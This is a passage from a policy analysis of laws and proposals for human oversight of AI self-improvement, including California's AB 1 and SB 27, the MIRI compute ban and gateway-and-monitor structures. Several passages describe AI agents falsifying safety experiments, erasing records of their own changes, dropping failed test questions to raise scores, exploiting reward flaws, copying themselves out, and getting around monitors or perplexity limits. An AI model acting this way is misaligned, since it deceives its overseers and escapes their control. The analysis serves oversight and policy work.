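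A sales ban would miss models that a company uses only internally, so California would have to regulate the training itself. It would have a strong case if people in California directed the run, even if the chips were in Texas, but a weak one against a Texas company that trained in Texas and sold nothing in California. For now, few frontier developers would be out of reach, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters and main research operations in California, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes.

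### Who is responsible when nobody runs the system?

Most regulation holds people responsible for things they know about and control. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomous AI weakens the link between responsibility, knowledge and control. A person sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it and may recruit other agents. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the people using it may not know those weaknesses. A court could treat the agent like an employee or a tool, but in either case responsibility generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm and taken precautions.

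An approval rule avoids part of this problem because the offence is starting a run without permission, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw what the model would learn. But the offence still requires a person who started the run. If the network is fully decentralised, that person might be hard to identify, or no one might be able to stop the run later.

The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits, for example, 100 Ether (a cryptocurrency) into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a different account. If thousands of people do this, an observer can't easily match the deposits to the withdrawals. The programs are "smart contracts", which run automatically on a public network. At first the developers could change the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony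 with more than 1,100 participants.

In August 2022 the US Treasury banned dealings with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) held for a federal appeals court that Tornado Cash's unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. They weren't contracts in the legal sense either, since a contract needs two parties and the pools had no operator. The code also kept running despite the sanctions, so the hackers could still withdraw their money.

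The trial court had ruled the other way. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the court considered Tornado Cash an entity and thought the organisation behind it had an interest in the pools because they produced revenue. Willett found that any fees came through separate programs that people could still change, and he did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity.

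The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but the criminal cases continued. *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* (Stone, 2026) says that Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash founder, has one conviction from 2025 and will be tried again in April 2027 on money-laundering and sanctions charges. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated a similar service, and found the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough.

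Under these cases, it matters who can still change a decentralised training system. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes contracts that operators can update or disconnect from those that nobody can alter. Covenant-72B was closer to the first kind because Covenant AI changed its training settings during the run, so a court would have little trouble finding someone in control.

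A future network without an operator would be harder to regulate, but *Van Loon* would not make it legal. The court interpreted the word "property" in a 1977 law, which Willett suggested Congress might update. A ban on taking part in unapproved training would apply to people's conduct, whether or not anyone owned the network. Training also needs much more from its participants than Tornado Cash does, because it stops unless people keep supplying expensive chips. The law could forbid each of them to do so. The government would still have to find them and, for a serious criminal penalty, probably prove that they knew what they were doing.

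The ruling may also encourage developers to give up control early, because they are easier to hold responsible while they can still shut a system down. A law could counter this by requiring approval before a developer makes a training network impossible to change or stop.

### What do directors owe their shareholders?

Company directors already have a legal reason to monitor what their companies' AI systems learn. Nearly all the leading US AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee serious risks. Under *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors set up no system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

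Stanford Law School argues that directors' duty of oversight extends to AI systems that permanently change how they improve themselves, become better at doing so, and work with little human review. Even a logistics company might have such a system if its routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice-cream maker that had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. Control of self-improving AI could be as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, though no court has ruled on this.

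Suppose a safety officer warns the board that research agents have begun erasing the records of their own changes. If the directors ask no questions and let the agents continue, shareholders would have evidence that the board consciously ignored a warning. If instead the board had a working safety committee that never heard about the problem, a shareholder lawsuit would probably fail, because carelessness isn't enough to prove bad faith. Delaware courts dismissed a similar claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to break into customers' networks. Senior officers have a duty of oversight too, so a chief technology officer who hid the warning from the board could be liable.

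This duty can apply to training inside a company without new legislation, but it is a poor substitute for an approval rule. It requires directors to set up a reasonable reporting system and respond to warnings, and courts usually let them choose how. Directors could decide, after proper discussion, to let agents train models unsupervised. The duty also protects the company, whose shareholders may have benefited from the faster research.

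Shareholders have a stronger claim if the directors ignored a specific legal obligation. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report on risks from internal use. If Congress pre-empted those requirements, shareholders could lose some of their best evidence. According to Stanford Law School, no known case has tested the argument.

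### What happens at the border?

A developer that disliked California's rules could move its researchers to Nevada, or abroad if it disliked American rules. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that US laws apply only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. An American company that kept its researchers at home but trained on rented chips in Norway might therefore escape a ban that didn't mention foreign training.

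Congress could close this gap with a one-sentence provision, because it can regulate American companies wherever they operate. It would have much less power over a foreign company with no staff, chips or customers in the United States. But a frontier developer would find it difficult to relocate. Besides the model weights, which fit on a hard drive, it needs tens of thousands of chips, enough electricity to run them and employees willing to emigrate. A few people who fine-tune open models could move easily, but they may have little reason to, since their own government probably can't find them.

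In June 2026 the US government showed that it can act quickly against a company within its jurisdiction. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the kind of power that Bernstein and Junger had challenged, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

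The Commerce Department did not need a new statute or a definition of self-improvement. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has withdrawn a model from use, but an order to stop training inside the company could be much harder to verify, even if it were just as quick to issue. Fast action can also leave companies unsure of the rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials were still withholding details of the framework in early November.

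International agreements have so far done little to prevent relocation, and none requires human approval of training. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

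In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office outlined a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Human oversight" could include approval of training, or it could mean only supervision of finished systems, as under the EU AI Act. The compact could involve the United States and China, which are in the G20 but missing from the Paris Call, but G20 declarations are not legally binding.

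## Would approval at a few decisive steps work better?

An approval rule for all learning would apply to a hobbyist's five-minute experiment as well as a frontier developer's next model. Several proposals drop most approvals and keep a human decision only where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Someone can delete the result if an agent's experiment on a small model goes wrong. But if a company uses a flawed successor for its research, that model may have written code and data for the next one before anyone finds the flaw.

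### The 2025 workshop

Clymer and colleagues started from the 2024 Beijing red line and found that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", so they asked what developers should do at a minimum as agents take over AI research. Twenty people from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking in several countries discussed this at a two-day workshop. They broadly agreed on two kinds of risk, two thresholds and four recommendations.

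One kind of risk comes from automation. A company under competitive pressure may hand most of its research to agents, and its staff may then miss accidents, misuse or an agent pursuing unintended goals. Such an agent could put dangerous material into training data, falsify a safety experiment or fail to report harmful behaviour in any models it grades. It could also use the company's chips for its own research. A rogue employee could cause similar harm through the agents.

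The other kind comes from speed, because safety measures and laws may fall behind what models can do. Theft also becomes more dangerous, since a stolen model could keep improving outside the company. A model that copied itself out of the company could do the same.

A developer reaches Threshold One when losing its agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If such a layoff would halve output, the developer reaches the threshold once agents have more than doubled output. Anthropic may already have reached it, if Kwa is right that its researchers' output has at least doubled.

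AI agents may never cross Threshold Two. To cross it, they must be able to bring themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define catastrophic capabilities as enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little human help" means at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Little computing power" means anything below 100 times what frontier developers use for training, which is a generous limit. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training runs would take almost three years to grow that much.

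The workshop recommended that frontier developers do two things before Threshold One and two more before Threshold Two:

1. Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and make sure they are safe, even after agents take over the work.
2. Have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
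3. Quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research.
4. Have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software, including model weights.

None of these is an approval rule, but the second depends on one, because a monitor can recognise an unauthorised run only if the company has decided who authorises runs and how. The first would make approval more meaningful, because people would be expected to understand what they are signing. Clymer and colleagues add that developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

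Developers have little time left to prepare. According to the paper, published in April 2025, most safety practices take more than two years to put in place, so a developer that started then would still be working on them in the spring of 2027. The thresholds are also only non-binding "communication tools", so a developer could cross one unprepared without breaking any promise.

### A structure for automated research

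In December 2026, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a more specific proposal by Ginns and colleagues. They argue that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and finance assume that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone responsible. Recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions. They don't want to rely on a moratorium, because every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to join and accept verification, and no such agreement is in sight.

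Suppose a company wants agents to spend six weeks looking for a cheaper way to train its next model. The agents would work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could affect the outside world only through a gateway. The gateway would be ordinary software, not an AI model. It would record every action, allow only operations that people had approved in advance, and be able to stop any action immediately. An agent could not propose one action and then run a different one.

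Before the six weeks begin, the company's researchers sort the expected work into risk tiers, which determine whether a person has to look at each step.

| Step | Human decision | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, such as a small experiment | People approve this kind of work in advance | A monitor from the same developer checks every action, and another developer's monitor checks samples |
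| A change to the next model's training or its tests | People read a written case and sign off | Both monitors check it |
| Creating a successor or putting it into use | A person always signs off | Both monitors check it |
| Restarting work after a monitor has frozen it | A member of an outside panel decides | No monitor can lift the freeze |

Tests are in the higher tier because the person who approves a successor relies on their results. For example, a model might fail 45 of 500 safety questions and score 91%. An agent then removes 40 questions it considers badly written, 32 of which the model had failed. The score rises to 97% although the model hasn't changed. The agent may have been right about the questions, but someone should decide that before the safety officer sees the new score.

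The outside panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board. Any monitor could freeze a run at machine speed, but nobody inside the company could restart it. The restart rule would remove the conflict of interest a manager would face if a competitor were close behind and a freeze were costing money every hour.

The panel's workload would depend on what triggers a freeze. In August, Anthropic's system for checking agents' actions in advance blocked roughly 690 actions a day. If each block froze a run and took ten minutes to review, the panel would need about 14 people working full days, every day. If only the 50 cases a week that Anthropic's software marks as most urgent triggered a freeze, one person could review them, but the panel would then depend on the company's software to choose the right 50.

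The second monitor may be harder to arrange, because a company would have to let a competitor's model examine changes to its training. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that this would happen only if the company were willing or a law compelled it.

They based each of the five hypothetical incidents in their test on something AI systems had done in real experiments. The structure would have stopped three of the five. The people who designed the structure also chose the incidents, so these were not a random sample of possible incidents. Even if they had been, three successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The two failures would matter most if they involved a successor, which might have helped build another model before anyone intervened.

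The rule for successors also needs a definition of a new model. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 144 versions of Composer in 30 days, and each may differ little from the one before. If the law required approval only for a large change from the previous version, Cursor might never need approval. The law could instead require approval based on the total change since the last version a person approved, measured by test scores or the computation spent since then. Cursor could then make small updates without approval until together they amounted to a new model.

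### California's AB 1

A California bill, AB 1, would give some similar ideas legal force by strengthening SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. Lawmakers had weakened SB 53 before passing it by removing compulsory independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

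Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1, sees another weakness. Her office writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. The public knows about many of them because companies chose to disclose them.

The table compares SB 53 and AB 1. SB 53's size limits come from PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, and its reporting schedule comes from the California Legislature's analysis. Mowshowitz gives AB 1's compute threshold, and Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports the change in the number of casualties.

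| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue last year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | Developers assess each frontier model before using it internally |
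| Independent oversight | No compulsory audit | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Slower than in AB 1 | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |

Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. According to Newsweek, developers would have to assess and address this risk before they used a model internally or released it. This timing would close the gap that product law leaves, since a model can start building its successor as soon as it is finished. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues pointed out that the American and British AI safety institutes tested models only before public release and could not track the ones companies used internally.

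Suppose a large developer finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants 2,000 copies to work on the company's research. SB 53 would not count the model as a frontier model, but AB 1 would require the developer to first assess whether those copies could start a cycle of self-improvement. An evaluator inside the company might find the assessment weak and warn the state's Office of Emergency Services, which could order the company to suspend the model's use or training.

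As Bauer-Kahan's office and Newsweek describe it, AB 1 lets the state stop a developer but doesn't require the developer to wait for permission. If the Office of Emergency Services takes no action, the research goes ahead. The FDA's system has the opposite default, so a slow or understaffed agency would hold up a new medical device.

Evaluators would still make it harder for a company to treat its risk assessment as a formality. The state would assign them, so a developer couldn't swap a strict one for a more lenient one. AB 1 also strengthens protections for whistleblowers, who may know whether anyone took the assessment seriously.

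The bill can move forward when the legislature returns in January. California's attorney general sponsors it, and Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, expecting lawmakers to fix its technical problems. A companion bill, SB 27, would add limits on the pace of research.

### What have the companies promised?

In September 2026, some frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators on these terms, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September.

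OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements for a first phase of evaluations with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord. They may still lead to fuller access, since they cover only the first phase.

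In its 2025 safety policy, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, Google DeepMind warns that people could misuse models that speed up AI progress, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". This covers a thief who uses a stolen model to build a stronger one, but not clearly a well-meaning team whose agents pass a hidden flaw to a successor model. Google DeepMind may deal with that risk under another heading. Anthropic and OpenAI also had policies in 2025 that listed risks from autonomous AI improvement.

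The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI cover what outsiders can see. An evaluator with an employee's access might read the plan for a successor model and question the engineers but, like most employees, could not stop the model. A promise to seek approval would have to name who can refuse and commit the company to wait for an answer.

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's assessors, so it has relevant experience but also stands to gain from better terms. It wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or disprove, and to publish the results. For example, a company might claim that a named person approved every large training run in October. An evaluator could check this against the cluster's records, which would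 be much easier than judging whether the company is "safe".

Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw, and some people in the industry want more than promises. Microsoft has published a paper calling for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that industry standards "aren't enough on their own", Newsweek reports.

### What does a narrower rule gain and lose?

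Requiring approval at fewer steps mainly gives reviewers more time for each one. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 experiments a day would take 104 full-time reviewers. Suppose people review only the 50 that involve a change to the next model's training or tests, and spend two hours on the written case for each. Thirteen people could do this, and they would have time to read the code and ask questions. They might still defer to a confidently worded case written by an AI, but they would at least have a chance to find its mistakes.

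This saving depends on people sorting the work correctly. If they wrongly put 10% of the important changes in the routine tier, five a day would go ahead without anyone reading them. The monitors might catch some, but the first monitor comes from the same developer as the agents, and the second checks only a sample of routine work.

Fixed steps also spare regulators from deciding when self-improvement has begun, because every successor model needs approval either way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to develop gradually, and notes that there is no consensus on what signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. Many employees will also know when a company starts using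 a new model, so a missing approval is easier to discover than one unapproved experiment among thousands.

Having one named person sign for a successor also gives that person a reason to ask for more tests, because they have to answer for all the edits together. When thousands of people each approve small edits, nobody may be responsible for the combined effect.

Approval has a drawback whether the law requires it before or after training. Before training, a refusal does the company little harm, but there is no model to test. Afterward, reviewers have evidence to examine, but the company has already paid for the training and may be counting on the model to keep up with competitors. The Centre's structure requires a signature both before a company creates a successor and before it promotes one, which is better than either alone. The first reviewer can approve creation on condition that the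 model passes particular tests, and the second can then refuse a model that fails them without having to invent a standard under pressure.

A narrower rule also relies more on the developer, which installs the gateway, sorts the work and tells the reviewers what counts as a successor. If a developer sent some of its agents around the gateway, the monitors would miss their work and the official record would leave it out. Embedded evaluators could look for that work, which is a good reason for the state to assign them and guarantee their access.

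A narrow approval rule doesn't reach developers the government doesn't know about. Someone training an open-weight model at home has no outside panel, and an open network may have nobody who could sign off on a successor model. This gap is acceptable for now because the most capable models belong to a few companies that regulators can find. It would become much more serious if someone stole the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief wouldn't seek approval. The fourth workshop recommendation, on security, is therefore as important to a narrow approval rule as the signatures are.

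## Which other limits have been proposed instead?

Several proposals don't require human sign-off, because a signature can't prove that the signer understood the training plan. Some limit quantities that an inspector can count, such as operations, months or chips. Others make developers pay for the harm they cause, or let officials switch a model off.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would set two limits on the largest developers. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

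One limit caps the share of a company's computing power that can go to frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running research agents. The other is a waiting period. For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, its developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to make material improvements to frontier designs or training methods. The developer may still train the model further, test it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

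Both limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

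| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The research cap and the waiting period |
| July 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services' power to set further limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of companies' reports |

Focal News describes the cap as a limit on computing for recursive self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues describe it as covering all frontier research, including runs that people direct at every step. If the cap is that broad, an inspector enforcing it would not have to find out who made the decisions, and a court would not have to define self-improvement.

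#### How a waiting period slows research

Suppose a company takes three months to build each new generation of models, and each model does most of the work on the next. Without a waiting period, the company produces four generations a year. If each model must wait three months before starting research, a model finished on 1 January may start on 1 April, and its successor is ready on 1 July. The company then produces two generations a year.

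If a generation takes g months to build and the wait lasts w months, the number of generations a year is

n = 12 / (g + w)

| Time to build a generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 2 |
| One month | 12 | 3 |
| One week | 52 | 3.7 |

A three-month wait keeps the company below four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. The wait therefore slows the company only slightly while research is slow, but a great deal once AI systems do most of the research, which is when supporters of a limit most want one.

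The example assumes that research stops during the wait, but an older model whose own wait had ended could continue it. The company might still finish a new model every three months, but each would be developed with help from a model one generation behind the newest. The time lost depends on how much better the newest model is at research.

The waiting period restarts whenever the weights change, so the rule also discourages online learning. If Composer were a frontier model and Cursor a covered developer, the latest version would never become eligible for research, because Cursor replaces it every five hours. Cursor would have to freeze a copy and wait for that copy to become eligible.

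#### How the cap works

The cap takes effect immediately, however much research has been automated. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research, and the law caps research at 30% of the total. The company could cut research to 30 units and give the rest to customers. Or it could keep research at 60 units and expand everything else from 40 units to 140, though few companies could find that many chips or customers quickly.

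A fixed percentage loses its effect as a company grows. If a company cuts research to 30 units but doubles its total computing every year, its research will be back at 60 units after one year. The Office of Emergency Services is supposed to prevent this by reviewing both limits every quarter. It could also delay the internal use of models that automate research and require companies to reserve a minimum share of their computing for safety work. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options.

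Officials would base these decisions on monthly reports in which companies describe their models' capabilities and how they divide their computing power. The reports would also include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. METR has found such surveys to be weak evidence, so the computing figures would probably matter more.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and it has no criminal penalties. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of its worldwide revenue if that is more. The bill leaves this percentage blank too. At $1 million a day, one violation lasting a year would cost $365 million, which a company might be willing to pay to stay ahead. If the percentage were 0.1%, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year.

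#### What the bill's supporters criticise

Lifland and colleagues worry most about smaller models. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do research with its newest small model while it waits for its newest large one to become old enough to use. They think algorithms are improving so fast that the small model would probably beat any large model the company was allowed to use.

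This may overstate the problem if the wait is short. With a three-month wait and a new generation every three months, the best large model available would be three to six months old. If it was trained with 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match it only if algorithms became ten times more efficient in that time. Even at the top of the range Barnett cites, that would take almost seven months. But a small model can also learn from a large model's answers, which makes it much better for its size, and it is unclear whether the bill would prevent that. The exemption would also matter more if the state chose a longer wait.

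The $1 billion test leaves a related gap. It counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company that moved its research to smaller models might escape the cap altogether. A company could also let others do the research. A start-up with access to a new model could use it for AI research from the day of release, while the model's developer had to wait. If the developer then bought the start-up or hired its staff, it would get the results early.

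Companies would have to obey the cap from April 2027, but no independent party would verify their reports until 18 months later, and the regulator could not audit them in the meantime. If a company built a new generation of models every three months, it could build six generations before an independent party checked its figures.

Those figures would also be easy to adjust, because each developer may choose how to count its operations. Suppose half of a company's chips do research at 40% of their peak speed and the other half serve customers at 20%. Research takes 50% of the company's computing if measured by peak capacity, but 67% if measured by operations performed. If the cap were 60%, the company could comply by choosing to measure peak capacity.

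The waiting period may be even harder to enforce. Lifland and colleagues call its definition good but somewhat vague. The company's systems log which model its research agents ran on, so an inspector could check that. But an engineer could ask the new model for a training idea through the public chatbot, then write the code with an older model, and the research cluster's logs would look normal.

The whole bill may also come too late. One member of the group has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI surpassing human AI researchers, and the others expect it later that year. Even the April date is ambitious, because California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent.

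#### Objections to the bill

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but expects "some very good objections to its key provisions". Industry support is mixed. Some OpenAI employees back the bill, while Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, likes other parts of it but worries about a cap set as a fraction of computing.

A cap on the fraction of chips used for research favors larger companies. Under a 30% cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 for research, while a more cautious rival with 200,000 chips could use only 60,000. A lab that only did research would have no customers to use the other 70% of its chips. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid these problems but would need revising more often.

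Mowshowitz also predicts that critics will call the bill a gift to the big labs, because regulation often protects established companies. This objection is weak because the bill restricts only the largest companies, which gives their smaller competitors an advantage.

Foreign competition is a more serious objection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 will gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. If both estimates are right, American companies could lose their lead under the bill. Its supporters can answer that governments could use the time to negotiate limits that also cover China.

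Congress may settle the matter first, since a Senate draft, like the House one, would override state AI laws.

### An international ban above a compute threshold

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and run its executive council. The agreement would divide training into three bands.

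| Training computation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | A night of AutoResearch, about 10^19 |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | Covenant-72B, about 5 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | GPT-OSS-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |

The middle band is an approval rule, but an international authority gives the approval. Inspectors would also check that the developer used only approved training methods. A novel method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

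To enforce these bands, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and bring them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster outside those facilities more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. An owner could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed but would find it very hard to break the ban alone. Twenty owners who combined their clusters over the internet could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, if the slow connections didn't reduce efficiency.

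Inspectors would at first visit the monitored sites to check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might reduce the need for visits.

The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers train equally capable models below its thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take only 10^22 in just over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. A single advance can also bring a large gain. One estimate is that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate.

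The coalition would therefore forbid research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, while allowing safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. It would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes these checks more feasible. But a researcher can think about a better algorithm without using any chips, and AI agents that can do the research would not appear in a register of people.

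Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Countries outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. The coalition could respond with export controls, sanctions and, if those failed, other ways to disrupt the project. They also concede that neither the US nor China is worried enough to sign, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

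The plan also depends on timing, because it leaves existing models in use and relies on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues write that if a model can already automate AI research, governments would also need to control how people run it, which requires more invasive checks. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August suggests that governments may not have long before the plan stops working without those controls.

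### A limit on how capable models may become

Computation is only a rough guide to ability, so OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit ability directly. On 30 November 2026 they proposed that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would move over time.

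The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the passage has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i )

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Labs might agree, for example, that no model may have a perplexity below 4 on a secret collection of texts until its developer has shown that certain safeguards work.

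This measure is easy to calculate and changes smoothly during training, and a developer can track it during a run and stop before exceeding the limit. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent or a person improved the model.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that labs could easily game it and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

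The last point is the most damaging, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab could stop pre-training just above the limit and then use reinforcement learning to train the model to do AI research. The limit would then shift effort towards a method that has already led models such as Composer to exploit flaws in their rewards.

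A developer could game a perplexity limit even more simply by altering a model's output so that every correct token got half its usual probability. This would double the perplexity without making the model any less capable. A tester with access to the weights could catch this, but one who only received the probabilities might not. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of research ability would be harder to evade, though labs would have to agree on the tests and keep them secret.

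### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law lets developers train as they like and holds them responsible for the results. It doesn't require an inspector inside the company, because an injured person has a reason to sue. In principle, it can also apply to hobbyists, since a court doesn't need a compute threshold to decide that someone was careless.

California is already testing developer liability. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor the models that broke into Hugging Face. White reports that Bonta also supports a new bill on developer liability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the state dropped earlier liability provisions before it passed SB 53, and blames industry lobbying for weakening the law. A ballot measure submitted to the California Attorney General would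 go further and make frontier companies bear the cost of several kinds of harm, including loss of human control, much as environmental law makes polluters pay.

Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators are considering a duty to design AI products safely, with a role for federal courts. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The design duty could apply to autonomous training if a court decided that a careful company would have supervised the training.

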